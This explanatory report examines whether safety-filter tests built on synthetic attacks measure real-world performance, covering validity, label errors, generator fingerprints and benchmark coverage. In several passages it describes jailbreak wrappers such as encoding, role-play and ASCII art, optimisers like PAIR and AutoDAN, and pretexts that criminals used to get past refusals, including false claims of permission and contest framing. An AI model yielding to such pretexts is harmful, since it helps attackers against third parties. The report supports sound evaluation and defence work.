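# Validity of safety-filter evaluations that use synthetic attack data

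## What does testing a safety filter on synthetic attacks measure?

A safety filter, or guardrail, is software that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs and blocks any that violate a policy. It can be a classifier, a set of rules, or a language model prompted to act as a judge. Most filters protect products built on large language models, such as chatbots and AI agents (programs in which a model takes actions through other software).

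Safety filters are usually tested on synthetic attacks, which are written for the test by a person, a template or another language model and not aimed at a live system. People may read the resulting percentage as a forecast of how the filter will perform against those who really want to misuse the system. Whether that forecast holds is a question of validity, a term from measurement theory for how well an instrument measures what it is meant to measure.

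### Where a filter sits and what it checks

A filter can sit in front of the model, behind it, or inside it, where it reads the model's internal signals. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak filters (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), describes filters in all three positions as assessing a piece of content and then allowing or blocking it, with a stock refusal replacing the model's answer after a block. An attack does harm only if the filter allows it and the model then complies. Models have their own safety training and refuse many requests without a filter's help, so an attack that gets past the filter doesn't always produce a harmful answer. A tester therefore has to decide whether to count the filter's misses or the harmful answers.

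A filter's position limits what it can catch. An input filter stops an attack before the model processes it, but it can't catch harm that appears only in the output. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing company Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives the example of a media generator that produces an inappropriate image from a harmless prompt.

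Inside the filter, separate checks each target one kind of violation, a violation being a breach of the policy that the check enforces. Five types are common:

- Harmful content: requests for, or text containing, such things as violence, weapons, fraud or hate.
- Jailbreak: a user's attempt, through prompts, to get around the restrictions on a model's output. This is the definition of the US standards agency NIST (2025), which lists role-play and encoded text among the techniques.
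- Prompt injection: instructions that compete with those of the application's designer. In the direct form the user types them. In the indirect form an attacker plants them in a document or web page that the model will read.
- Private data: personal details or confidential text that the model picked up in training or received as working material.
- Output screening: any of these policies, applied to the model's answer.

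A detection rate is meaningful only if it is clear which policy the attacks break, because each check's definition determines what counts as a miss. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* documentation, a plain request for bomb-making instructions is not a jailbreak because it has no manipulative framing. A separate moderation check should catch it. The check described in OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* inspects what an agent does. If the user asks for the weather in Tokyo and the agent also tries to wire money to a stranger, the check flags the transfer. It also flags a weather tool's response that contains the user's bank balance, which another vendor might classify as a private data problem.

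### The two error rates

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags. Suppose a test contains 200 attacks and 300 harmless messages, and the filter flags 150 of the attacks and 15 of the harmless messages. Its detection rate is 75% and its false-positive rate is 5%.

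A developer can usually improve a filter's detection rate or its false-positive rate at the expense of the other. OpenAI's jailbreak check flags a conversation when the judging model's confidence passes a threshold. The documentation suggests starting at 0.7, then raising the threshold to reduce false alarms or lowering it to catch subtler attempts. A filter that blocks everything detects 100% of attacks, so a detection rate reported without its false-positive rate is nearly uninformative. Such figures are common, however. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compares six published defences and finds a usable false-positive rate for three.

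A test that includes harmless items may still have too few of them. OpenAI's test of its prompt injection check has 1,486 attacks and 97 harmless samples. One false alarm in 97 already exceeds 1%, so the detection rate "at a 1% false-positive rate" depends on the single harmless sample that each model scored as most suspicious. The documentation gives this detection rate as zero for three of the four models.

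### Why testers write their own attacks

Real attacks are rare in ordinary traffic. ToxicChat, a public dataset of prompts that people typed into a chatbot demonstration, is one of the few test sets that use prompts from real users. Roughly 7% of its test prompts are toxic, so an annotator would read about fourteen to find one, and even that one may not be an attempt to defeat a filter.

Privacy and the cost of labelling make it harder to find attacks in production data. OpenAI's account of its moderation system, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), describes how engineers drew production data at random, masked personal information, ran the latest moderation model over the samples and sent a selection to human labellers. Part of the selection was random, and part came from samples that the model had scored above a threshold. This is a sensible way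 to spend a labelling budget, but an attack that the current filter scores as plainly harmless is unlikely to reach a labeller except through the random part. The labelled attacks therefore lean towards those the filter already scores as likely to be harmful.

Storing attacks is also a liability. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the overview page for its filter toolkit, tells developers to avoid keeping content the filter blocks, and mentions personal data and child sexual abuse material among the reasons to be careful. A developer who follows this advice deletes the attacks the filter caught and has no label to identify the ones it missed.

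Companies that run large services can still build test sets from real traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production filter whose operators used live traffic to build tests for six new threats. For three of the six, no public benchmark existed before theirs. Outsiders, including most academics and filter buyers, have no such traffic.

Synthetic attacks avoid these problems. They cost little, expose nobody's data, and seem to need no separate labeling, because the author meant to write a violation. OpenAI's test pool for its jailbreak check has 18,673 attack conversations from three public collections. Three quarters of them come from a single collection of attacks made with GPT-4o. The pool also has 12,433 harmless conversations, which GPT-4.1 wrote by expanding single prompts into five-turn dialogues. The developers then sampled 4,000 conversations, half attacks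 and half harmless.

*Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025), a practitioner's guide on hamel.dev, advises against relying on synthetic data when nobody can verify that it is realistic. This is a problem for safety filters because evaluators write synthetic attacks when real ones are scarce, and the same scarcity makes it hard to check whether the synthetic attacks are realistic.

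### From a test score to a claim about deployment

In a hypothetical example, a filter has separate checks for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injection and private data. Its testers write 1,000 synthetic attacks, 250 for each check, and every attack contains a single violation. A jailbreak attack, for example, tries to talk the model out of its rules without yet asking for anything harmful. Only the intended check ever fires on these attacks. The filter blocks 860 of them, and the testers report that it detects 86% of attacks.

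*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides the right tools for working out what the 86% supports. The paper discusses attack success rates, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer out of a model, but its argument also applies to detection rates. "The filter blocked 860 of these 1,000 items" is a descriptive claim, which the test results establish directly. "The filter detects 86% of attacks" is an inferential claim about attacks outside the test. "The filter is good enough to deploy" is an evaluative claim, which also requires judging whether the detection rate is the right thing to care about.

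The inferential step has a simple form. Let G be the testers' way of producing attacks, and let D be the real attack distribution, meaning the mix of attacks, with their frequencies, that the deployed filter meets. The 86% estimates the probability that the filter blocks an attack from G. The sentence in the testers' report concerns the probability that it blocks an attack from D. To get from one to the other, the testers need three premises:

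1. The test items are real violations of the policies that the checks enforce.
2. The items represent the real attack distribution.
3. The filter will go on meeting the same attacks later.

Methodologists classify the ways such an inference can fail. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses four standard types of validity from the social scientists Shadish, Cook and Campbell: construct, internal, external and statistical conclusion validity. The paper covers trials with human participants, but all four types apply to tests of filters with small changes.

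Statistical conclusion validity is the easiest to secure. If the 1,000 attacks are a random draw from everything the testers' method could produce, the 95% confidence interval for the 86% runs from about 84% to 88%, or wider if many of the attacks are near-copies of one another. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The interval describes G, so 10,000 more attacks from the same source would narrow it without bringing it any closer to D. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats repeatability as necessary but not sufficient, and asks evaluators to state the population and the intended use before they interpret a score. On its own, the 86% supports a statement only about further attacks that the same testers would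 write in the same way.

Construct validity concerns whether the test measures how well a filter catches violations, which assumes that the test items are real violations. Bean and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover several kinds of evidence, and found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered any such evidence. The assumption that the items are violations can be badly wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a well-known set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found requests for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the providers' policies forbids. Of the ten prompts under political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly permissible.

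Synthetic attacks that break no policy can make a filter's measured detection rate too high or too low. Suppose a filter blocks 860 of 1,000 synthetic attacks, a measured rate of 86%, but 100 of the 1,000 break no policy. If the filter correctly let 80 of those 100 through, it blocked 840 of the 900 real violations, and its true detection rate is 93%. If it blocked all 100 because they sounded alarming, it blocked 760 of the 900 real violations, or 84%.

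Much the same arithmetic applies when an automated judge decides whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate equals TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate and TPR and FPR are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge makes a different mix of false-positive and false-negative errors on each system.

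All three premises assume internal validity, which here means that the filter produced the blocks and did so because of the violation. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted how many of a protected system's refusals came from the filter and how many from the model behind it. The filter's share was 0%, 41–45% or 99% in three settings that would have the same description in a results table. A tester who counts refusals by the whole system can therefore credit the filter with refusals that came from the model. Internal validity can also fail through shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a pattern in the benchmark that does not hold outside it. All the attacks in the larger part of OpenAI's prompt injection test use one published attack method. A check could score well there by recognising that method's phrasing, and the score would not distinguish this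 from recognising injections in general.

The remaining two premises are claims of external validity, meaning that a result carries over to other attacks, settings and times. In the invented test, the equal split of 250 attacks for each of the four checks is a design decision, not based on observed attacker behavior. Artificial Analysis similarly averages three datasets with equal weight so that the largest does not dominate. Such choices make results easier to read but leave open how they relate to any real mix of attacks. Among the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% took their items solely from readily available data and another 27% did so in part, while fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks.

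An evaluation also needs to define "one attack", because the success rate depends on how many attempts are allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 attempts at each prompt, while the older one had a single attempt. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. The invented test gives each attack one attempt, but a real attacker can try many times.

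Evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that researchers seldom establish external validity. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of dangerous behaviour by AI models and found that none had high external validity. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to achieve it for the most dangerous behaviours. Filter testers are better placed, because real attacks on deployed systems do occur and the obstacle is mostly getting access to them.

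NIST notes that an evaluation measures vulnerability at a particular moment, that new attacks can change the assessment, and that current methods may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find. For example, a test set drawn perfectly from the traffic of the service in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* before its six new threats appeared would have contained no examples of them.

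## How are synthetic attacks made and labelled, and what errors does this build in?

How testers make the 1,000 attacks in the hypothetical test affects what conclusions the 86% can support. Most test sets mix several methods. People write some attacks by hand, a language model writes more to fit a policy, software disguises these attacks, and testers re-run attacks that others have published. Each item also needs a label for whether it breaks the policy. The label on a synthetic attack usually records what its author intended, but the text doesn't always match that intention.

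### Methods of writing attacks

Writing by hand gives testers the most control over each item. For *BELLS-O*, a benchmark that compares 33 safety filters, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) wrote 30 prompts for each of ten categories of harm. They skipped an eleventh category, harm to minors, for ethical reasons. They acknowledge that their backgrounds influenced which topics they thought of and how they phrased the prompts. Writing by hand is also slow, so testers often use the results as seeds, examples from which a model or a script makes more.

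A language model can also write attacks directly from a policy. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also known as GuardSet-X, is a dataset built from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law, education and social media. A web-browsing agent collected the documents, and GPT-4o extracted over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules from them. Models with little or no safety training then wrote statements, questions, instructions and conversations that break a given rule. The dataset has more than 100,000 entries, including harmless ones.

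Working rule by rule lets a tester trace a filter's miss to the rule it failed to enforce. But a rulebook lists what its authors thought to forbid and doesn't show how often people try it, so a test set can cover the rules thoroughly and still contain a very unrealistic mix of attacks.

*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers fewer topics in more depth. A model proposes a tree of topics, experts review the top two levels, and a second model adds a third level. The second model was trained on 2,576 expert-written examples, and reviewers judged 88% of its output accurate, compared with 60% for the same model without that training. Another model searches for research papers and reports on each topic and extracts details such as the country and the social group affected. A template combines the topic and these details into an instruction for writing a query. The search ties the subject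 of each query to a documented harm, but a model still writes the wording.

Rashid and colleagues judge a dataset by how many failures it reveals, and their queries made chatbots fail up to five times as often as human-written ones. Revealing many failures is a sensible goal when looking for weaknesses but a poor one when estimating a failure rate, because a method tuned to find failures will find more of them than ordinary use would.

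Wrapping lets a tester turn one plain harmful request into many attacks with little effort. The tester disguises the request, for example by encoding it, translating it into a language with little training data, placing it in a role-play scenario or burying it among innocent questions. Waibl and colleagues applied nine such procedures to 720 base prompts, 100 of them harmless, and had 6,406 items after discarding 74 failed translations.

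Items made by disguising the same request in different ways are not independent, because a filter that misses the request in one disguise is more likely to miss it in another. Waibl and colleagues measured this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. The median design effect was 1.8, so their 5,507 harmful items carry about as much information as 3,060 independent ones.

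A disguise can also stop an attack from working. Waibl and colleagues test filters without a model behind them, so they don't check whether a disguised request still works. Filters did worst on ASCII art, which draws the request's letters out of keyboard characters, and the median filter caught 11.6% of these items. If the protected model can't read the drawing either, some of those misses are harmless.

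If every attack in a test mentions weapons and no harmless item does, a filter can score well by looking for the word. To prevent this, Kang and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful examples into harmless versions that keep the topic but comply with the rule. A filter has to detect the change of intent to classify both versions correctly. If a rewrite still violates the rule, a filter that correctly blocks it is recorded as raising a false alarm.

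Reproduced attacks come from re-running a published attack method. Kang and colleagues started with three strategies, such as giving the filter an extra reasoning task to distract it. They then refined the attacks with PAIR and AutoDAN, two published algorithms that use feedback from a model to improve an attack over many attempts. Attackers could really use these techniques, but each resulting attack is fitted to the model that supplied the feedback. Waibl and colleagues left out such attacks and included only fixed examples of the general pattern. They argue that a filter's score on optimised prompts partly reflects the model used to find them. This makes comparisons between filters fairer, but it excludes the attacks a persistent opponent would use.

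### The BELLS-O pipeline

The main BELLS-O dataset contains 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 in each of eleven categories, and 300 harmless ones. Waibl and colleagues describe its construction in enough detail to show where errors can enter:

1. **Sources.** In most categories, 30 prompts are hand-written, 40 come from published datasets and 30 are synthetic. Two categories had too few usable published prompts, so the synthetic share there is larger, and the total number of synthetic prompts is 380.
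2. **Planning.** An uncensored version of a Mistral model reads the hand-written prompts for a category, groups them by subtype, writes five new examples and drafts instructions for generating more.
3. **Generation.** The same model follows those instructions and writes prompts in batches of 15. Each new batch comes with a list of all earlier prompts and an order not to repeat their ideas. Four batches give 60 candidates.
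4. **Filtering.** Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, selects the best 40. Its instructions are to reject vague, implausible or trivial prompts and to keep only one from each group of near-duplicates.
5. **Human approval.** The researchers cut the 40 to 30 by hand. Two of them approved every prompt in the dataset, including the hand-written and published ones, and discussed their disagreements.
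6. **Paraphrase.** Another model rewrites the synthetic prompts to remove the style of the model that generated them.

The three-way split is meant to limit the influence of any one author or source, but it only partly does so because the hand-written prompts are the seeds for most of the synthetic ones. A subtype of harm that the researchers overlooked is likely to be missing from both.

Filtering and approval also favour clear cases. The two approvers required unambiguous harm, an identifiable victim and clearly visible intent, and they excluded borderline prompts. This makes the labels more trustworthy but removes the requests on which a filter is most likely to err, so detection rates are probably higher, and false-positive rates lower, than they would be on less clear-cut prompts. Waibl and colleagues expect borderline items to raise false-positive rates but did not measure the effect.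 NodeSyn selects for difficulty, which has the opposite effect on scores, so the same filter can score too well on one carefully made synthetic test set and too badly on another.

### Generator fingerprints

Waibl and colleagues added paraphrasing to the pipeline because of a suspicious result in their first evaluation. Ministral 3B, a small Mistral model acting as a filter, detected about 97% of the harmful prompts and far outperformed the other filters, but a Mistral model had also written the synthetic prompts. The researchers attributed the score to a generator fingerprint, a statistical trace that a language model leaves in its text and that a related model can detect.

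To remove the trace, they had the Mistral model rewrite about 7,000 human-written texts, then trained a paraphraser to turn each rewrite back into something like the original. After paraphrasing, Ministral 3B's detection rate fell to about 94%, and no other filter's score changed materially. If paraphrasing had simply made the prompts harder to detect, the other filters' scores should have fallen too.

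Detection fell by three percentage points across all 1,100 harmful prompts, or about 33 prompts. Paraphrasing changed only 380 of the prompts, so detection on those fell by nearly nine points. That is enough to change a ranking, though the figures are rounded and come from one early run of one filter.

Waibl and colleagues then compared each filter's detection rate on the paraphrased synthetic prompts with its rate on all other prompts. Of the 24 filters, 20 detected a larger share of the synthetic prompts, and the median gap across all 24 was 2.8 percentage points. The gaps for filters built on Mistral models ranged from 1.2 to 4.9 points, which is not unusual among the filters tested. But each gap has a margin of error of about three to six points, so the comparison could miss a small remaining fingerprint.

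The comparison combines two very different kinds of non-synthetic prompt. Separating them, for six of the systems, gives a less simple picture:

| Filter | Hand-written | Published datasets | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.9% | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.7% | 79.0% | 81.9% |
| Ministral 3B | 89.7% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8% | 93.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 97.9% | 94.7% |
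| gpt-oss-20b | 66.8% | 66.9% | 51.8% |

Synthetic prompts were easier than hand-written ones for 23 of the 24 systems, but harder than published ones for 17. The published prompts may be unusually easy because developers have trained their filters on public datasets or similar material. The finding that synthetic attacks are slightly easier therefore holds for this mixture of prompts, but might not hold for one with more published prompts.

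The synthetic prompts also have a different mix of categories. Harm to minors accounts for 70 of the 380 synthetic prompts and none of the hand-written ones, and filters detect it better on average than any other category. A rough calculation from the average detection rate in each category suggests that this imbalance and a smaller one in another category together account for about 0.8 points of the gap between synthetic and other prompts.

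The two Claude models have the two largest gaps, at 19.6 points for Haiku 4.5 and 12.2 for Sonnet 4.6. Haiku 4.5 had also selected the synthetic prompts, and Waibl and colleagues can't rule out that it favoured prompts that are easy for Claude models. Any model that helps choose the items may give itself or related models an advantage, so keeping only the generator and the paraphraser out of a comparison is not enough.

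Paraphrasing can also change a prompt's meaning. In one published example, a question about how to set up a shell corporation in a tax haven to hide sources of income became a question about how to set up an anonymous offshore company for money laundering. The explicit mention of the crime probably makes the paraphrase easier to catch. Waibl and colleagues noticed a similar effect in their separate set of harmful model responses, where paraphrasing removed hedges and sometimes amplified the harm.

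A generator's stylistic fingerprint matters most when it reveals the label. In the main dataset, all 380 synthetic prompts are harmful, and none of the 300 harmless prompts came from the same generator. A filter that blocked everything in that generator's style would catch every synthetic attack and raise no false alarms, without recognising harm. The set of model responses is less prone to this problem because one model wrote both the harmful and the harmless responses, although under different instructions.

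Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced test data for the US defence research agency DARPA to evaluate software that detects network intruders. The laboratory simulated ordinary traffic and ran attacks alongside it. John McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, criticised the lack of evidence that the simulated traffic resembled real traffic. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection*, then compared the simulated traffic with traffic from a university server and found artefacts that distinguished the two.

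One artefact was in the time-to-live field, a counter in each packet that limits how far it can travel. The values 126 and 253 occurred only in attack traffic, while most ordinary packets had 127 or 254, so a detector could find attacks by reading the counter. When Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the data, the five detectors they tested caught fewer attacks, but for more plausible reasons. A time-to-live value is easy to inspect once someone thinks of it, but a language model's style is spread over thousands of small word choices. A filter can rely on that style without anyone being able to identify the cue.

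### Tests of realism

One way to look for such artefacts is a realism test, in which a judge tries to tell real texts from synthetic ones. The judge can be a person, a language model or a classifier trained for the purpose.

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) uses a judge model to improve synthetic training data for filters at the bank JPMorgan Chase. A generator writes attacks, and the judge compares one real and one synthetic text, identifies which is which and gives reasons. A third component rewrites the generator's prompt to keep the features that led the judge to mistake synthetic text for real and drop those that revealed it as synthetic. The cycle repeats until further changes bring little benefit.

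The method seems to help. On real user queries that people had labelled, a small filter trained on this data reached a macro F1 of 0.92 for prompt injection, compared with 0.86 for the same filter trained on attacks from a single pass of the generator. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and macro F1 averages it over the harmful and harmless classes.)

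The judge's task of telling real texts from synthetic ones was ambiguous, because all the real texts were harmless queries and all the synthetic ones were attacks. When Lakara and colleagues let the optimiser rewrite the judge's prompt too, the prompt soon defined real texts as safe and synthetic texts as harmful, so the judge was detecting harm, as a filter does. They then froze the judge's original prompt, which limited it to language patterns and coherence. This stops the prompt from drifting, but the judge still can't test whether synthetic attacks are realistic without real attacks to compare them with, and those are scarce.

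Where real text is plentiful, trained classifiers find differences between it and synthetic text. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) gave a language model three of a person's past replies on the social network X and asked it to write the next one. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 real examples. They then trained classifiers to label replies as human, prompted or fine-tuned. The best classifiers reached a macro F1 of 0.73 in German and 0.70 in English, compared with about 0.33 for guessing. Replies from the fine-tuned model were the hardest to tell from human ones. Social media replies are not attacks, but the result suggests that a model needs real examples to learn a realistic style.

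A judge's failure to tell synthetic texts from real ones is weak evidence of realism when the test is small, as realism tests often are. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) generated 10,000 course reviews and had a pool of 32 real ones for checking realism. If a judge in a test of about that size classifies 60 texts, half of them real, and gets 26 right, its accuracy is 43%, with a 95% confidence interval of 32% to 56%.

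The interval includes 50%, so the test does not show whether the judge does better than, worse than or the same as guessing. The interval also includes 35%, and a judge that is reliably wrong can tell the two kinds of text apart but swaps their labels. To claim that the judge performs no differently from guessing in practice, the tester must first choose the largest difference from 50% that would not matter. If that margin is ten points, the whole interval must lie between 40% and 60%, and this one extends well below 40%. If the judge scored 50% on 400 texts, the interval would run from about 45% to 55%, and the claim would hold for that judge and those texts.

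Waibl and colleagues tested four commercial detectors of AI-written text on five human-written prompts, five raw synthetic ones and five paraphrased synthetic ones. The detectors flagged the raw prompts with scores of 95–100% but rated the paraphrased ones about the same as the human-written ones. Waibl and colleagues point out that such detectors measure a generic machine style. They may therefore miss the specific trace that a related model can detect.

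A small experiment in the same paper suggests how subtle such traces can be. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a harmless story about a boy on a bicycle, once in a fresh conversation and once just after summarising a dangerous topic such as atomic weapons. A new copy of the model, asked which story seemed more threatening, picked the one written after the dangerous topic in all ten scenarios. When the earlier topic was bananas, its choices were at chance level. The effect was weaker in the next version of the model and unreliable across other developers' models, so the experiment shows only that a hidden trace is possible.

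The model also gave poor reasons for its choices. In a related test, Waibl and colleagues asked it to explain a single choice in seven separate conversations. Its explanations were confident, but they followed the wording of each question and disagreed with one another. This is a concern for methods like that of Lakara and colleagues, which use a judge's explanations as instructions for improving the generator. The better results on real queries suggest that the explanations were useful there, whether or not they were accurate.

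### Intended and verified violations

A realistic text can still have the wrong label, because a model may write something quite different from what it was instructed to write. Aperstein and Apartsin told their generator which aspects of a course each review should mention and whether the opinion should be positive, neutral or negative. They then had a stricter model audit 250 of the reviews, and it found 77% of the intended aspects but the intended opinion in only 42% of cases. An instruction to break a particular safety rule may be easier or harder to follow than an instruction to write a neutral review of a lecturer. These rates therefore don't carry over to attacks, but they do show that the instruction alone is an unreliable label.

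Automated audits also make mistakes. Aperstein and Apartsin tested their auditing model on real reviews with human labels, some of which they had deliberately falsified. The model rejected 89% of the labels with a reversed opinion, but accepted only 69% of the correct ones. Some of the apparent mismatch in the synthetic reviews is therefore probably the auditor's error. Discarding every item that fails such an audit makes the remaining labels cleaner, but also removes many valid items, perhaps especially the subtle ones.

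Human reviewers check different things. Rashid and colleagues had people check whether each query was relevant to its subject, and 2% of the self-harm queries were not. In a sample of 700 automated ratings of chatbot answers, reviewers found 60 errors, or 8.6%. But a relevant query doesn't necessarily break a filter's policy. A question about self-harm may come from someone looking for help, and a filter that lets it through may be right. Rashid and colleagues also ran their queries through three filters and reported the share that each labelled safe, but this share is a miss rate only if every query breaks that filter's policy.

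As the earlier example with 100 such items showed, attacks that contain no violation can make a measured detection rate too high or too low. In general, if m is the measured detection rate, e the share of items with no violation and f the share of those items that the filter flags, then:

true detection rate = (m − e × f) / (1 − e)

If 50 of the 1,000 attacks in the hypothetical test contain no violation and the filter lets all 50 through, its true detection rate is 860/950, or 90.5%. The measured and true rates are equal only when f equals m, meaning the filter flags mislabelled items as often as real violations. A good filter flags them less often, so this error tends to make good filters look worse than they are.

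Testers can estimate e for the formula by checking a random sample of the items. Waibl and colleagues reviewed 200 of their 1,000 harmful model responses in this way. If a check of 200 items from the hypothetical test found 10 without a violation, the 95% interval for e would run from about 3% to 9%. Assuming the filter lets all such items through, its true detection rate would be between 88% and 95%, before counting any other source of uncertainty. The sampling error of the 86% was only about two points each way, so modest uncertainty about the labels can affect the result more than the limited number of attacks does.

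### Harmless requests in a jailbreak wrapper

Some disagreements about labels come from different definitions of an attack, not from errors. For example, a user might combine a harmless request for a cake recipe with a standard jailbreak instruction to ignore safety training. Whether this counts as an attack depends on whether the definition requires the request itself to be harmful.

Waibl and colleagues label harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers as harmless, because they want to measure whether a filter detects harmful intent. By this standard, the median false-positive rate on these items was 50.4% for the five filters built to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, and 14.2% for general language models used as filters. The most extreme case, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of the jailbreak attacks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless items.

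The opposite label is also defensible. An operator may want to know about anyone who tries to override the model's instructions, whatever they ask for, since an attacker can test a wrapper on a harmless question first. Under that policy, many of Lakera Guard's false alarms count as correct detections. The 250 jailbreak attacks in the hypothetical test ask for nothing harmful, so they count as attacks only under this policy. Under the BELLS-O rule, all of them would be harmless items, and every block would be a false alarm.

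How often models flag harmless requests depends on the type of wrapper. The median general model flagged none of those that were only translated into a less common language, but 43.5% of those placed inside a structured document, a format that can include an explicit command to ignore safety training. Users have far more innocent reasons to translate a question than to include such a command. Labelling all wrapped requests by a single rule therefore mislabels some items under almost any practical policy.

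The false-positive rates also rest on less varied data than their precision suggests. Each is an equal-weight average over three datasets, and in one of them all 836 harmless items wrap the same sentence. If a filter happens to be unusually likely to flag or pass that sentence, a third of its score reflects its response to that sentence.

The question a filter is asked must match the labels. Waibl and colleagues asked the general models whether a prompt was harmful, including in the tests of prompt injection. But an injection can carry a fairly harmless instruction and still be an attack on the application. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b detected 44.5% of attacks on one injection dataset with many such items, but 93.9% on another dataset. Waibl and colleagues note that a prompt written for injections might narrow the gap between the general models and the specialised filters. Until someone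 tries it, we can't tell from the lower score whether the model fails to recognise injections or correctly answers a different question.

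## How do real attacks differ from synthetic ones?

Nobody has a complete record of real attacks on safety filters, so researchers rely on four partial sources: chat logs that criminals left exposed, AI companies' reports on users they caught, scans of the public web for planted prompt injections, and contests in which people attack a system for a prize. These sources show fairly well what real attacks look like, but are much weaker evidence of how often each kind occurs.

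### Criminals' chat logs

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, published a study of prompt histories that AI tools such as coding assistants had saved on attackers' computers. Some users were writing malware, some were running fraud or spam operations, and some were looking for software vulnerabilities, not always illegally. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate trickery. Most of the time the user simply claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model complied. The methods that succeeded were of four main kinds:

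- Claims of permission: the user says that they own the target or have approval to test it. Some users saved a blanket approval in the tool's memory, so that it applied to every later session.
- Security-test framing: the user describes the work as a capture-the-flag contest, where players break into systems set up for the purpose, or as a bug bounty, where a company pays outsiders to report flaws.
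- Split work: the user spreads a risky task over several sessions and files, so that no single request looks like an attack.
- Neutral wording: the user avoids verbs that sound malicious.

Google Threat Intelligence Group saw similar pretexts among users of Google's Gemini models, who posed as security researchers or contest players. Google describes one user who was refused, reframed the request as a contest exercise and got help, then kept using the pretext for several weeks. Google observed its users as the model's provider, while Talos worked from files on the attackers' side, so the two records are unlikely to have all the same gaps. Because both found such pretexts, there is good evidence that they are widely used.

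Evaluators can't use the logs to set the weights for a realistic test, because Talos doesn't report how many sessions used each method or how often each one worked. The logs also record whether the model complied but not whether a separate filter flagged the request. When one user's model refused, the user switched to a model without safety training and finished the task there. An evaluation of a filter on the original service could have counted that as a successful block.

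### Which attacks the test sets cover

Test sets draw heavily on published research. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) examined how much of that research six public benchmarks cover. They used a language model to list every attack in 932 papers on attacks that works on a deployed model, which produced 6,366 mentions. Merging different names for the same attack reduced these to 2,521 groups. One well-known method, GCG, had appeared under 29 names.

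The researchers sorted these groups into a taxonomy of 507 attack types. They added 106 of these because they seemed possible, although no paper in the collection mentioned them. They then placed every type in a grid, with the attacker's goals as rows and techniques as columns. Each technique is defined by the defence it gets around. Persuasion, for example, defeats a model's safety training, and obfuscation defeats the filtering of inputs. The table gives the number of attack types in each cell, with a tick if at least one of the benchmarks tests that cell.

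| Goal | Direct instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio, video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 ✓ | 108 ✓ | 125 ✓ | 53 ✓ | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacked tools or systems | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 ✓ | 0 |
| Stolen information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 ✓ | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells. HarmBench, which tests requests for harmful content, covers four, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test prompt injection against agents, each cover the other two. The remaining three benchmarks cover no additional cells. None of the benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt a service, such as those that make a model use far more computing power, although one published attack of this kind made a model use 46 times as many tokens.

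The boundaries between cells are somewhat loose. The taxonomy has no attack types for stealing information through indirect injection, although two benchmarks test such attacks. When a second language model reclassified 200 attacks, its choice matched the original cell for 80.5% of them.

Six of the 24 cells (25%) contain about 80% of the attack types. Neither figure estimates the share of real attacks that the benchmarks represent, because both are based on research output. The taxonomy gains an entry for a new cipher but not for repeated use of a known attack, such as a false claim of ownership.

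The grid shows where the Cisco Talos logs and the benchmarks differ. The audit puts an attack in the top row if it succeeds when the model writes something harmful, and in the second row if it succeeds when the model takes an action. Talking a coding assistant into probing someone else's live system, as users did, therefore counts as hijacking tools by persuasion. That cell has four of the 507 attack types, and none of the benchmarks tests it.

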